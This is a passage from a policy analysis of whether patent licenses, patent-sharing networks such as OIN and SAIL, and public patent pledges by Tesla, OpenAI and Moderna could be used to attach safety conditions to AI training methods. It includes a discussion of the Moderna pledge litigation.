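Academics usually publish as soon as their results are ready, but a developer that does this can lose the chance to patent its work. Suppose a laboratory posts a paper about a new training method on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, on March 1, 2026. The paper becomes *prior art*, the public knowledge against which patent offices judge whether an invention is new. Even the inventors' own publications count as prior art unless a grace period applies.

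American law gives inventors a year to file for a patent after they disclose an invention. Europe allows six months, and only for disclosures made in abuse of the inventor's rights, such as a breach of confidence, or for displays at certain officially recognized exhibitions. China also allows six months, for cases such as leaks, recognized exhibitions and certain official academic meetings. Neither Europe's exceptions nor China's cover a paper that the inventor voluntarily posts online.

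Under an international treaty, an applicant who files in one country has twelve months to file in others and keep the original filing date. The outcome for the laboratory therefore depends on when it first files.

| First application | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2026, with the other countries added by February 26, 2027 | The paper does not count against it | The paper does not count against it | The paper does not count against it |
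| September 1, 2026 | Saved by the grace period | Fails | Fails |
| March 2, 2027 | Fails, a day late | Fails | Fails |

Claiming priority from a US application filed in September doesn't make the method patentable in Europe, because the priority date is still six months after the paper. The February filing protects only what it describes. If the laboratory adds a technique to the paper after that filing, it may lose the right to patent that technique in Europe and China while keeping its rights to the rest.

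Waiting to file is risky even in the United States. The grace period covers the inventors' own paper and later publications of the same method by others. But if another group posts an improved version in June, it may count as prior art and make a broad claim filed in September look obvious.

So a developer can patent a method and still publish it, if it files the patent application first. Filing first requires some legal work and perhaps a few weeks' delay. A company can plan for this, but it is harder for a graduate student with a conference deadline and no patent lawyer.

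The rule is much stricter for methods that are already public. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. Unless it had already filed an application somewhere, it lost the chance to patent GRPO in Europe and China that day, and its American grace period ran out in February 2025. Nobody can now use a patent to attach safety conditions to a technique whose inventors published it over a year ago without filing. Any standard methods in that group are permanently free for any developer to use, careful or careless, and new patented methods have to compete with them.

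### Reading a claim and getting around it

Premise 2 of the argument is that the people whose conduct matters need the method. How badly they need it depends partly on the wording of the claim, since someone infringes only by doing everything it lists. DeepMind's application is a good test. Its first claim, which was still pending when the office ruled and could change before any grant, breaks down into five requirements. The table compares them with DeepMind's own technique and two other ways to reduce forgetting. One mixes examples from the old task into the new training. The other, synaptic intelligence, keeps a running record during the first training of how much each weight helped to reduce errors.

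| What the claim requires | Elastic weight consolidation | Mixing in old examples | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model already trained on a first task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An approximate probability distribution over the weights' possible values, computed from the trained weights | Yes | No | No |
| An importance value for each weight, taken from that distribution | Yes | No | No, it measures importance differently |
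| Data for a second, different task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting the original weights under a penalty based on those importance values | Yes | No penalty | A similar penalty, based on different values |

Anyone who still has the old data can easily avoid the claim by mixing that data into training. Synaptic intelligence is a harder case. It falls outside the claim's literal wording, but American courts can also find infringement by *equivalents*, when a substitute does substantially the same thing in substantially the same way with the same result. DeepMind could argue that both techniques protect important weights with a penalty. A competitor would answer that measuring importance during training is a different way. If DeepMind had added the probability distribution to its claim to satisfy an examiner, a court would normally stop it from using equivalents to recover what it gave up.

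Suppose a patent claim on GRPO required comparing each answer's score with the average for the whole group. A programmer could make a trivial change and compare it with the average of the *other* answers instead, a method called leave-one-out. In a group of eight with two right answers, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right answer would then be 0.857 above the average instead of 0.75, and each wrong answer 0.286 below it instead of 0.25. Every gap grows by exactly one seventh, which the programmer could largely cancel by making each training step smaller. A court would have good reason to call the leave-one-out version an equivalent, unless it was public before the filing date, because a patent owner can't use equivalents to cover what was already known. Returning to PPO, with its separate critic, would be a real alternative but would use more computation.

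The first claim of Google's granted patent on the Transformer doesn't cover the models behind most of today's chatbots. The claim requires an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, but those models have only a decoder. Google later obtained another patent on decoder-only networks. A patent owner can close gaps in coverage this way, but it has to foresee them and keep paying for applications.

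### Which methods are hard to replace

Broader patent claims are harder to design around but more vulnerable to challenge. A claim to "training a language model by comparing its answers" would be very hard to avoid, but would probably fail as abstract or obvious. A claim that specifies every step of a formula is easier to get, but also easier to avoid. The most useful patents for this proposal would cover an idea that is new and specific, but that other developers would still find difficult to do without.

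Basic architectures are the hardest AI methods to replace. Companies have built software, chips and years of experience around the Transformer, so replacing it would mean giving up much more than one technique. Methods that make training dramatically cheaper are also hard to replace, for as long as the saving lasts. Patents on changes to a training formula usually give much less leverage, because several similar formulas often work about as well.

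A patent owner's bargaining power is roughly the advantage its method has over the best free alternative. Suppose a training run costs $50 million and a patented method saves 10%. A company would probably accept $1 million of safety tests to save $5 million. If the tests also delayed its product by three months, it might prefer to pay the extra $5 million and use the older method.

Conditions are even less effective when the patent covers a safety technique. If a laboratory patents a way of making models refuse to help with weapons, and licenses it only to developers who test their models, a careless developer can skip both the technique and the tests. The condition would bind the developers who were trying to be careful. To influence a careless developer, the owner needs a patent on a method that developer wants, such as one that makes models cheaper or more capable. A laboratory worried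 about safety may not want to publish such a method.

The most dangerous uses also don't seem to depend on any one training method. Someone who wanted a model to help with a biological weapon could train it on worked examples, reward good answers with PPO or GRPO, or start from an open model and remove its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley noted that removing safeguards can be as simple as deleting a small share of the weights. A single patent could make only one of these routes illegal. It could influence large commercial developers, who compete on cost and would notice a 10% saving, more than it would influence a small group that needs only one working model.

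So premise 2 holds for some commercial developers some of the time, and hardly at all for people with malicious aims.

### Who owns AI patents

A patent owner can set conditions only on its own patents, and ownership of AI patents is spread widely. In its 2024 report on generative AI, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 54,000 inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023. About 38,000 came from China and 6,300 from the United States. The largest filers were Tencent, the insurer Ping An and Baidu, all Chinese. Calvin and Leung cite an older count for machine learning, in which Microsoft held the most US patents between 2000 and 2015.

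These totals are a poor measure of anyone's power over dangerous training. They include inventions that merely use AI, such as image editors, and the 54,000 filings include applications that patent offices may refuse. One patent on a widely used architecture could matter more than a thousand on chatbots for insurance claims. The counts do show that no single company could attach safety conditions to all AI development, since Tencent can't impose terms on Google's patents and a new laboratory with three patents can impose them only on those three inventions.

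Some owners have also already given up part of their control over their patents. Calvin and Leung mention a patent-sharing arrangement between Google and Tencent. Google could not simply impose a new safety condition on a company that already had permission to use the patent.

Joint research can also let developers avoid a safety condition. Under American law, each co-owner of a patent can normally use the invention and license it to others without the other owners' consent. If a company and a university jointly own the patent on a training method, and only the company requires safety tests, a developer who doesn't want to run the tests can ask the university for a license instead. To prevent this, the two owners would have to agree on the condition by contract before either licensed the method to anyone.

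## Mutual patent peace: the Open Invention Network and the Shared AI License Foundation

For decades, companies have used patent licenses to control each other's conduct, but mostly to stop each other from suing. The Open Invention Network (OIN), founded in 2005 to keep patent lawsuits away from the Linux operating system, licenses patents without royalties to any company that agrees not to sue other members over Linux. In April 2026, five companies launched a similar network for AI, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Rivals will evidently accept conditions in return for access to patents, but a promise not to sue is unusually easy to enforce, unlike a promise to run safety tests.

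### What happens when one member sues another

Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* gives members two kinds of patent license. Under section 1.1, OIN licenses its own patents to members for any product or service. Under section 1.2, members license their patents to one another, but only for the "Linux System", a list of open-source software packages that OIN maintains. For example, a member carmaker can use another member's patents to run Linux in its dashboards, but not to copy that member's engines.

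Suppose a cloud company, A, and a cash machine maker, B, are both members of OIN. A sues B, claiming that the Linux software in B's machines infringes one of A's patents. B has an immediate defense, because A licensed that patent to B by joining. B can enforce the agreement against A directly, even though each signed only with OIN.

Under section 3.4, A's license to OIN's patents also ends the day it files the suit, without a vote or a warning. A probably loses the other members' licenses too, since the agreement defines a licensee as someone whose OIN license has not ended, though the definition is convoluted and A could dispute this. Section 3.4 does not cancel the licenses A has given, so the other members can keep using A's existing patents for Linux, and A should still lose its suit.

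If A instead sues over an operating system that B wrote itself to do the same job as Linux, A hasn't broken the agreement, because B's system isn't on the list. But section 3.3 lets B suspend its license to A until a court dismisses the claim. During the suspension, B can sue A over A's use of Linux without losing its own OIN license. FOSS Force's *Open Invention Network Shifts to Tiered Funding and Expands Linux System* compares this sort of deterrence to mutually assured destruction.

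A might try to avoid this by selling the patent to a non-practicing entity, which makes nothing and so has no use for OIN's licenses. Section 5.1 lets a member transfer a patent only if the buyer takes it subject to the agreement. Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 FAQs* gives almost the same example and concludes that the buyer can't use the patent against a member over Linux. This rule matters a lot if Open Invention Network's *Facts at a Glance* is right that 87% of non-practicing entities' patents came from companies.

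A could also limit its commitments before suing, by giving thirty days' notice under Section 2.2. But it would then keep its OIN license only for products it already sold, and would get no rights to patents that other members acquired later. Existing members would still get rights to any patents A acquired in the following year, and A could not withdraw the patents it had already licensed to B.

### Defensive termination in other licenses

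OIN's section 3.4 is a defensive termination clause. Such clauses are common in open-source licenses, and their history shows which conditions users tolerate. Dolan (2026), of the Linux Foundation, described how the clauses changed in *For Approval*, a message about a proposed license for AI models. The early IBM Public License and Common Public License, and the React terms that Facebook abandoned, could end a user's permission over a patent suit unrelated to the licensed software. Later licenses mostly end permission only when the user claims that the licensed work itself infringes.

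The penalty varies as well. Under the Apache 2.0 license, from 2004, someone who sues loses only the patent license. Under some other licenses, they also lose the copyright license and have to stop using the software.

Dolan defends these clauses on grounds of symmetry, arguing that people should not rely on a license to use something while claiming in court that it is unlawful. The license he proposed, OpenMDW-1.1, extends the clauses to copyright suits, because developers of AI models are more likely to face claims about the works they trained on than about patents. It exempts people who sue only after the other side has sued them. A critic in the same *For Approval* discussion objected that someone who sued over a model could lose the right to use ordinary Python code that came with it. Meta's Llama licenses go further and also end for users who bring claims about a model's output.

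Developers would probably react the same way to a safety condition. They are more likely to accept a rule about testing the models they train with a patented method than a rule about every model they make.

### OIN's growth and its thin coverage of AI

OIN has over 4,100 members, which together own more than three million patents and applications. Membership was free for twenty years because IBM, Google, Toyota and five other companies had funded it with about $160 million. On January 27, 2026, OIN introduced annual fees, which range from zero for companies with less than $10 million in revenue to $24,000 for those with more than $500 million. On the same day, it added more than 650 packages to the Linux System, in a list called Table 13.

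Existing members can keep the older tables free of charge, but they get Table 13 only if they sign the new agreement. More than 300 have signed, according to Open Invention Network. They make up about 7% of the membership but own roughly a third of the patents.

Very little of the network's coverage concerns AI. Open Invention Network (2022) announced the addition of ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, and TVM, which prepares models to run on different chips. In Open Invention Network's *OIN Community Members Gain Access to More Patents* (2024), chief executive Keith Bergelt said the newest update left out AI because OIN takes a measured approach to new technologies. According to Open Invention Network's *Linux System Nominations*, Table 13 mostly adds cloud software and libraries for programming languages. OIN "expects" to add AI in later tables.

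Even then, the definition of Open Invention Network's *Linux System* would limit the coverage. Under the August 2024 edition, a package counts only if it is on the list, has a license that meets the Open Source Definition, and comes with the Linux kernel or is for use with it. New functions in later releases don't count until OIN adds them. If a member had patented GRPO, the DeepSeek training method, other members could use it through a listed package that contained it, but they would have no license for versions they wrote themselves.

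The Open Source Definition also rules out licenses that restrict what people may use software for, so a program released under a Responsible AI License can't be on OIN's list.

### SAIL and its members

SAIL took OIN as its model but covers AI directly. Its April 8 launch announcement (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026) named Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche, as founding board members. eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers, and Block and Figma as ordinary members.

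Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported that members license each other their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and on the software behind them, including training software. They do not share patents on hardware, user applications, interfaces, or field-specific versions of a model. Genentech could therefore share its patents on a general training technique while keeping those on a drug-discovery model to itself.

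According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licenses are worldwide and royalty-free, and members can't transfer or sublicense them. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

SAIL covers only a fraction of the more than 33,000 patent families advertised in the announcement. That figure includes everything the members had filed or acquired since 2019. A patent family is the group of patents on one invention in different countries. Scherer's analysis of LexisNexis data shows that the members' contributions are uneven.

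| Member | Share of its own patents that would probably qualify | Share of all qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | At most 7.8% |
| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

Anthropic has committed by far the largest part of its portfolio, but its patents add almost nothing to the total. IBM and Microsoft own about 92% of the patents that make membership worth having. If Anthropic wanted SAIL to impose a safety condition, it would have to persuade IBM and Microsoft, because nobody would worry much about losing access to Anthropic's patents.

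OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon had not joined at launch. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese companies but did not want members with a history of ignoring intellectual property. *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) described the network in late May as still seeking members. No reports of new members had appeared by early December.

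SAIL does not seem to impose any safety requirements on its members. Its announcement is about speeding up AI development and spending less on legal disputes, and neither it nor the accounts by Scherer, CMS and the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk mention a safety condition. Short summaries can leave out minor terms, but a lawyer advising AI companies would be unlikely to overlook a duty to test models before release.

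### Why a ban on suing mostly enforces itself

When A sues B over Linux, nobody has to investigate whether A broke the rule, because the lawsuit is a dated public document. The companies could still argue about whether a particular program belongs to the Linux System, but they can look it up on a list.

B also has a strong reason to respond, since it would have to pay any damages. Enforcing the rule takes B little extra work, because it has to defend itself in court anyway and can add the license to its defense.

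A, meanwhile, loses something valuable. The Open Invention Network (OIN) cites estimates that its license is worth $400,000 to $700,000 a year to a company. OIN is recruiting paying members, so it has a motive to cite a high figure, but even a tenth of that would exceed OIN's top fee of $24,000.

The system is much weaker against companies that don't need the licenses. A non-practicing entity that bought its patents from a non-member can sue without losing anything. OIN uses other methods against these owners, such as finding prior art and asking the patent office to cancel their patents. It says the Open Source Zone, a project it founded for this purpose, has succeeded about 90% of the time.

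### Replacing the lawsuit with a safety test

Now suppose the agreement instead required each member, before releasing a model, to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A skips the test and releases its model on a Monday.

B can see that A released a model, but not whether A tested it. If the rule required A to publish its results, everyone would notice a missing report. But A could publish a report on a weak test, in which its staff asked the model a few obvious questions and didn't seriously try to get around its safeguards. To prove that the test was inadequate, B would need A's records or weeks of its own work, and the two companies' experts might still disagree.

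B also hasn't suffered any injury. If someone does use the model to make a weapon, the victims will be members of the public, who have no rights under the agreement. The harm might come years later or never. B may even prefer to keep quiet, because a strict reading of the rule could also prohibit B's next release. A fierce competitor might report A to try to delay its product. That would provide some policing, but it would also encourage trivial accusations.

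A could still lose its licenses, but that only frees other members to sue for infringement, and A suffers only if one of them does. B would have to start a patent case over a breach that did it no harm, against a company it had joined the network to avoid fighting. Open Invention Network puts the cost of each litigation threat at $2.3 million to $4 million. A could reasonably bet that no other member would sue.

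Of the features that make OIN's rule work, only the value of the licenses carries over. A breach is harder to see and prove, and no member has a strong reason to act on it.

### A safety standard as a term of membership

A network could fix some of this by checking safety centrally. OIN's new agreement already has a suitable mechanism. Under section 1.2.1, members license the Table 13 packages only to members in "good standing", and a company's license ends on the day it loses that status. Open Invention Network's *Protect the Open Source Technologies You Rely On* currently defines good standing only as paying fees on time. The Linux Foundation's *Good Standing Policy* (2017) is similar.

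Good standing could also require a yearly certificate from an independent laboratory, confirming that the company had properly tested every model it released. B would no longer have to judge A's tests, because an administrator could check whether the certificate had arrived, as they do for a payment. Licenses for some technical standards already depend on conformity tests, and SAIL turns away companies on certain US government restricted-party lists, which is just as easy to check. The laboratory would make the hard judgments, so it would need expertise and enough independence to fail a company that was paying it.

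Supporters could also point out that patent networks can shape what an industry considers normal. Open Invention Network calls membership part of the "litmus test for authentic behavior" in open source. If most large AI developers belonged to a network that required testing, a company that stayed out would have to explain why.

OIN could make such a change quickly, since section 2.1 lets it amend the agreement on sixty days' notice. But a member needs only thirty days to limit its commitments under section 2.2. A company that disliked the safety rule could wait a month and still limit its commitments before the rule took effect, keeping its OIN license for the products it already sold.

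It is doubtful that members would want the rule, since they join to save money and trouble. Biel told Scherer that every lawsuit and threatening letter costs companies money, and that SAIL should free as much of that money as possible for innovation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expects SAIL's membership to "snowball" if it gathers momentum, because each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. SAIL's managers therefore have good reason to keep the terms undemanding, especially while the largest AI companies have not joined.

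OIN's figures give a rough idea of how much testing a network could require of its members. If OIN's license is worth at most $700,000 a year, a company paying the top fee comes out at most $676,000 ahead. It would leave rather than spend $1 million a year on tests it would not otherwise run. A frontier AI developer might value SAIL's patents much more highly, but its tests would also cost more. A company that already tests its models would pay only for the certificate, and might welcome a rule that made its competitors pay for testing too. A testing requirement would therefore tend to drive out careless developers while careful ones stayed.

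Powerful members could also negotiate exceptions. Sony and Philips, which helped to fund OIN, have exceptions from the Linux System for cameras, digital displays, user interfaces and about ten other technologies. IBM and Microsoft would be in a strong position to ask SAIL for similar exceptions. Companies that got none might look for another network. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer in China whom Scherer quotes, has already urged the Chinese government to set up its own patent-sharing pool modeled on SAIL.

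Competition law is another obstacle. Calvin and Leung warned that a joint refusal to license could breach antitrust law, and a group of competitors that expels another competitor risks that complaint. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the US Supreme Court held that expelling a member is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something competitors need. If neither is true, a court would weigh the benefits of the rule against the harm to competition.

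The more developers need SAIL's patents to train a competitive model, the more the threat of expulsion would deter a careless company, but the more plausible that company's antitrust case would be. The patents are probably closer to dispensable than essential today, because many major patent owners haven't joined, so both the deterrent and the legal risk are lower. SAIL could reduce the risk further by adopting a standard written by an outside body, applying it to every member, and giving a company a hearing before expelling it. Marks & Clerk expect questions about how SAIL governs itself and whether it owes outsiders licenses on fair terms, even if it has no safety rule.

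OIN's move to paid membership suggests a gentler approach. OIN reserved the new packages for those who agreed to pay, and did not force fees on existing members. SAIL could reserve extra patents, perhaps on some of the applications it now excludes, for members who accept a safety standard. Nobody would lose a license they already had, so members would have less reason to leave and weaker grounds to sue. But a careless developer would lose nothing by staying in the ordinary tier, unless it badly wanted the reserved patents.

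## One-sided pledges: Tesla, OpenAI and the Moderna ruling

A network such as OIN or SAIL has to win over its members before it can impose a safety rule, but a company can set terms for its own patents alone. Tesla and OpenAI have both promised the public not to enforce their patents against people who meet certain conditions. The value of such a promise depends partly on whether the company can withdraw it. The vaccine maker Moderna said it would not enforce its patents during the COVID-19 pandemic but later sued Pfizer and BioNTech, and in 2024 an English judge had to decide whether it could withdraw its pledge.

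### Tesla's definition of good faith

On June 12, 2014, Tesla announced that it would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who wanted to use its technology in good faith. On its own, "good faith" could mean almost anything, but the company has since published a definition. Tesla now "irrevocably pledges" not to sue over activity relating to electric vehicles or related equipment for as long as the other party acts in good faith. A company fails this test if it or an affiliate has done any of the following:

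- asserted a patent or other intellectual property right against Tesla, or asserted a patent against anyone else over electric vehicle technology
- challenged a Tesla patent
- marketed or sold a "knock-off", such as a product that copies the look of a Tesla

Helping someone else do these things also counts, as does having a financial stake in a lawsuit or challenge.

These conditions are strict. Suppose a company makes electric vans using Tesla's patented battery technology, a competitor sues it over a motor patent, and it countersues with a patent of its own. The van maker loses Tesla's protection, even though the competitor sued first, because it has now asserted a patent over electric vehicle technology. (The OpenMDW license makes an exception for countersuits like this one.) Tesla also describes no way to regain protection. It requires that a company "has not" done these things and sets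 no time limit, so one lawsuit could exclude the van maker permanently.

None of the conditions concerns vehicle safety. The van maker would keep its protection even if it sold vans whose batteries catch fire. The terms are an extended form of defensive termination. They discourage lawsuits against Tesla and other electric vehicle companies, and they protect Tesla's patents and designs.

Tesla calls its pledge a "standstill" and says that it is not a license. A license would make the van maker's use of the battery technology lawful, but under a standstill the use may still be infringement that Tesla has agreed not to sue over. Tesla expressly keeps its claims for damages for past infringement. If the van maker used the technology for four years and then challenged a Tesla patent, Tesla could demand compensation for those four years as well as for future sales. A licensee whose license ended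 would normally owe nothing for its use under the license. The standstill therefore gives Tesla a stronger threat than a license would, and the threat grows with every van sold.

In return, the van maker gets a fairly firm promise. Tesla describes the pledge as legally binding on itself and its successors. The pledge covers patents that Tesla acquires later, except those it owns jointly and those with conflicting obligations. Tesla also promises to transfer a patent only to a buyer who publicly agrees to give the same protection and to require the same of the next buyer.

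### OpenAI's exception for harm

OpenAI's pledge is much shorter. *Our approach to patents* (2025) contains all the commitments in one sentence, which begins "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". The pledge holds "so long as a party does not" threaten or assert a claim, start a proceeding, help someone else do so against OpenAI, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

OpenAI doesn't define *defensively*. The word usually means that a company will assert its patents only against someone who has attacked it first. If OpenAI means this, the first three exceptions just describe what counts as an attack, though in broad terms. A *claim* need not be about patents, so a software company that sued OpenAI over an unpaid bill could lose its protection.

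The exception for *harm* is broader because it doesn't require a legal dispute. It is the closest any of the AI patent pledges discussed so far comes to a safety condition. A company that used one of OpenAI's patented methods to build a tool for defrauding ChatGPT users would be harming "our users", and OpenAI could sue it for patent infringement.

But the exception has two large gaps as a safety condition. First, it covers harm only to OpenAI and its users. If someone trained a model with an OpenAI method and used it to help poison a city's water supply, the exception would apply only because some residents were presumably ChatGPT users. Second, it requires actual harm, so a developer who releases an untested model arguably doesn't trigger it until someone gets hurt.

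The intellectual property law firm MBHB also criticized the wording for giving OpenAI too much freedom. Its article *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) called the pledge a "paper tiger" and argued that a company could "harm" OpenAI by competing with it or by criticizing it, even fairly. MBHB wondered whether the article itself would count as harm. It also argued that a company whose chatbot made things up could be harming any customers it shared with OpenAI.

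A reasonable reader might interpret the pledge more generously and take "harm" to mean things like fraud, hacking and malicious software, not ordinary competition. OpenAI introduces the pledge by committing itself to "broad access, collaboration, and safety for beneficial AI", and says it supports others' efforts to develop AI models. These statements would make little sense if ordinary competition counted as harm, because the pledge would then protect almost nobody who had a use for OpenAI's patents. OpenAI could also argue that a broad word is more useful than a precise list of dangerous uses, because nobody can list them all in advance and the list would soon go out of date.

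This reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would understand, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it because OpenAI doesn't say how serious the harm has to be, whether it has to be intentional, or who decides. A startup whose product took customers from ChatGPT would probably win the argument, but it would have to pay lawyers to make it.

OpenAI also has few patents to withhold. MBHB found that it had 11 granted US patents in October 2024, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023. (Patent offices keep most applications secret for 18 months, so OpenAI may have had more pending.) MBHB thinks that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets. A threat to sue over so few patents would do little to discipline a careless competitor.

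MBHB's more basic objection is that a statement on a website is "an aspiration, not an obligation". It says that OpenAI's pledge would give an accused infringer no defense, that OpenAI could rescind it at any time, and that it probably would not bind a company that bought the patents. MBHB also dismissed Tesla's 2014 promise as empty. That seems unfair given Tesla's current terms, which call the pledge binding and irrevocable and directly address later owners of the patents. But whether a company can bind itself simply by declaring that it is bound is a question of law.

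### How a public promise becomes binding

Courts have several ways to hold a patent owner to a public promise. The main ones came up in the Moderna litigation, where the English judge applied English law and also heard evidence on American law.

| Legal basis | What the user has to show | Whether the owner can change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner made an offer, and the user accepted it and gave something in return | Only as the contract allows |
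| Estoppel or implied license | The user relied on what the owner said or did | Generally not, once the user has relied on it |
| Waiver, in American law | The owner deliberately gave up a right it knew it had | Not after the user has changed position because of it |
| Consent, in British patent law | The owner agreed to the use | Yes |

A contract gives the user the most security, but a public pledge is hard to treat as one because the user usually never replies. American law addresses this with the *unilateral contract*, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something. The usual example is a reward. If a woman offers $100 for her lost watch, a man who has seen the offer can accept it by returning the watch.

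However, he might have returned the watch out of honesty, with no interest in the reward. The judge in the Moderna case had to work out how a Massachusetts court would treat such a person, and two experts disagreed. A former chief justice of the state's highest court said that doing the act with knowledge of the offer was enough to accept it. A contract scholar said that this creates only a presumption of acceptance, which other facts can rebut. The judge preferred the scholar's view.

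A laboratory that adopts a training method because its owner has made a public pledge seems to be acting in response to an offer, like someone who returns a lost watch for an advertised reward. But a laboratory that invented the method independently, and was already using it when the pledge came out, would struggle to show that it accepted an offer or relied on one, because the pledge didn't change its behavior. Yet independent inventors particularly need a pledge, because a patent binds them too.

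*Estoppel* stops an owner from going back on its word when someone else has reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the change. An *implied license* is permission that a court infers from the owner's words or conduct. The experts on American law in the Moderna case agreed that both require some reliance by the user. A developer who wants this protection would benefit from keeping a record that it read the pledge and chose the method because of it.

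Consent requires much less of the user. Under the British patent statute, using an invention is infringement only if the owner hasn't consented. The user doesn't need a contract or proof of reliance, but the owner can withdraw consent.

### Moderna's promise and its second thoughts

Moderna published its pledge on October 8, 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was authorized in Europe or the United States. It said that, "while the pandemic continues", it would not use its COVID-19 patents to sue anyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic". It also offered to license its patents after the pandemic. The pledge ended with the kind of disclaimer that American public companies attach to their press releases, in which Moderna said that its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees".

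Pfizer and BioNTech were already far along with their own vaccine. In July 2020 they had agreed to supply the British government with 30 million doses if regulators approved it. They knew about Moderna's pledge from the start, but later accepted that it had not influenced their decision to make the vaccine.

By March 2022 rich countries had more vaccine than they could use. On March 7 Moderna issued what it called an update, promising never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies manufacturing in or for 92 low- and middle-income countries, as long as the vaccines were solely for use there. Everywhere else, it said, supply was "no longer a barrier to access", so it expected companies to respect its intellectual property and offered licenses on commercial terms. That August it began suing Pfizer and BioNTech in several countries. It sought damages for sales after the update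 but did not try to take their vaccine off the market.

The World Health Organization did not end the international emergency until May 5, 2023. If the pledge had lasted until then, Pfizer and BioNTech would have owed nothing for the intervening 14 months. Kluwer Patent Blog's *This may hurt a bit* (2024) put sales of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at over $75 billion since the beginning of 2021. It described the ruling as the first in the world on Moderna's pledge.

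In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of Justice rejected several of Moderna's arguments, including that its pledge never covered Pfizer and BioNTech because they had started work before Moderna made it and believed they were using their own technology. Richards pointed out that Moderna had offered protection to anyone "making vaccines" and mentioned that other vaccines in development might use its patents. People often can't be sure whether they infringe, so a company could deny needing the pledge and still benefit from it.

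Moderna also argued that the pandemic ended separately in each country once vaccines were plentiful, which in Britain meant July 2021. Richards answered that a pandemic is by definition a worldwide problem. But he also did not think Moderna had clearly tied its promise to the World Health Organization's decision. He said a reasonable reader "could not divine from the Pledge any algorithm" for finding the end date. If he had to choose, he would prefer the date in May 2023.

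The judge next had to decide whether a promise not to enforce a patent amounts to consent. An owner who makes that promise is in effect agreeing to the use, because a patent is only a right to stop other people from doing something, and the owner can stop them only by going to court. Other kinds of property may be different. A woman who tells her neighbor she won't sue him for borrowing her car hasn't necessarily agreed to his taking it. It made no difference to the ruling that Moderna was an American company that hadn't mentioned Britain or its patent law.

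Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent from October 8, 2020, until Moderna withdrew it on March 7, 2022, as it was free to do. Richards also rejected an argument that Moderna should have given them reasonable time to stop, so a manufacturer already in production could have been infringing the same day.

Pfizer and BioNTech objected that a promise Moderna could drop at any time would be pointless, because no manufacturer would invest based on it. Richards disagreed, reasoning that a manufacturer who needed certainty could ask for a proper contract, and could see from the pledge that Moderna was likely to respond well.

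### How much the boilerplate mattered

Companies include paragraphs about forward-looking statements because a 1995 American law, unrelated to patents, protects them from shareholder lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, as long as they label the predictions and add suitable warnings. Richards accepted that readers would see Moderna's paragraph as largely boilerplate, but thought they would not ignore it. He took it to mean that Moderna could change its mind, and that its statement was not a promise even before it did. Moderna had therefore made no offer that anyone could accept to form a contract.

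Jorge Contreras, the legal scholar who built the database of patent pledges, thinks this is a mistake. In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024), he writes that the wording "almost certainly played no role" in what Moderna originally intended. He believes the pledge should have lasted until May 2023. He also worries that companies in industries from telecommunications to agriculture, which depend on similar pledges, could no longer trust them if patent owners can retract them at will. But he welcomes the court's finding that the pledge had legal effect.

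Contreras is persuasive about the boilerplate, which few vaccine makers would have thought was addressed to them. But Pfizer and BioNTech would probably have lost without it. Richards also found that they had not accepted any offer, because they had already signed contracts for the vaccine and would have made it anyway. Without a contract with Moderna, they had only its consent, and he saw no reason why a patent owner could not withdraw consent. He also rejected their argument from American waiver law. He found that a temporary promise not to sue was not a waiver, and that even if it had been, Moderna retracted it before the companies changed their position because of it.

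Pfizer and BioNTech's case was weakest on reliance. Contreras argues that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine without the pledge, it would have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. The judge never had to consider this, because the two companies had abandoned their estoppel and implied license arguments before the trial. An AI developer who had switched to a patented method because of a pledge would have a much better case than Pfizer and BioNTech.

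No higher British court seems to have reviewed the ruling on the pledge. The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle* reported that all three companies said they would appeal after the 2024 judgments, but the appeals that followed challenged a different ruling. In a parallel trial, Mr Justice Meade had found one of Moderna's two patents valid and the other invalid. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Pfizer Ltd and others v ModernaTX* (2025) describes the July 2025 appeal as a challenge to his order. The Court of Appeal dismissed it in August, according to Klos (2025), a journalist who also reported that the pledge litigation in Britain had concluded. The UK Supreme Court's *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025) records that the justices refused permission for a further appeal on December 8, 2025, and that the only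 issue before them was the patent's validity. Richards's reasoning therefore stands, but it is the view of a single trial judge, and a higher court could still overrule it in a later case.

In March 2025 the regional court in Düsseldorf, Germany, reached the same result, holding that Moderna had revoked its permission with the second press release (Landgericht Düsseldorf, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt*, 2025). Pfizer and BioNTech had argued that Moderna's 2020 statement allowed them to use the patent until May 2023. BioNTech said it would appeal (Klos, *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer*, 2025).

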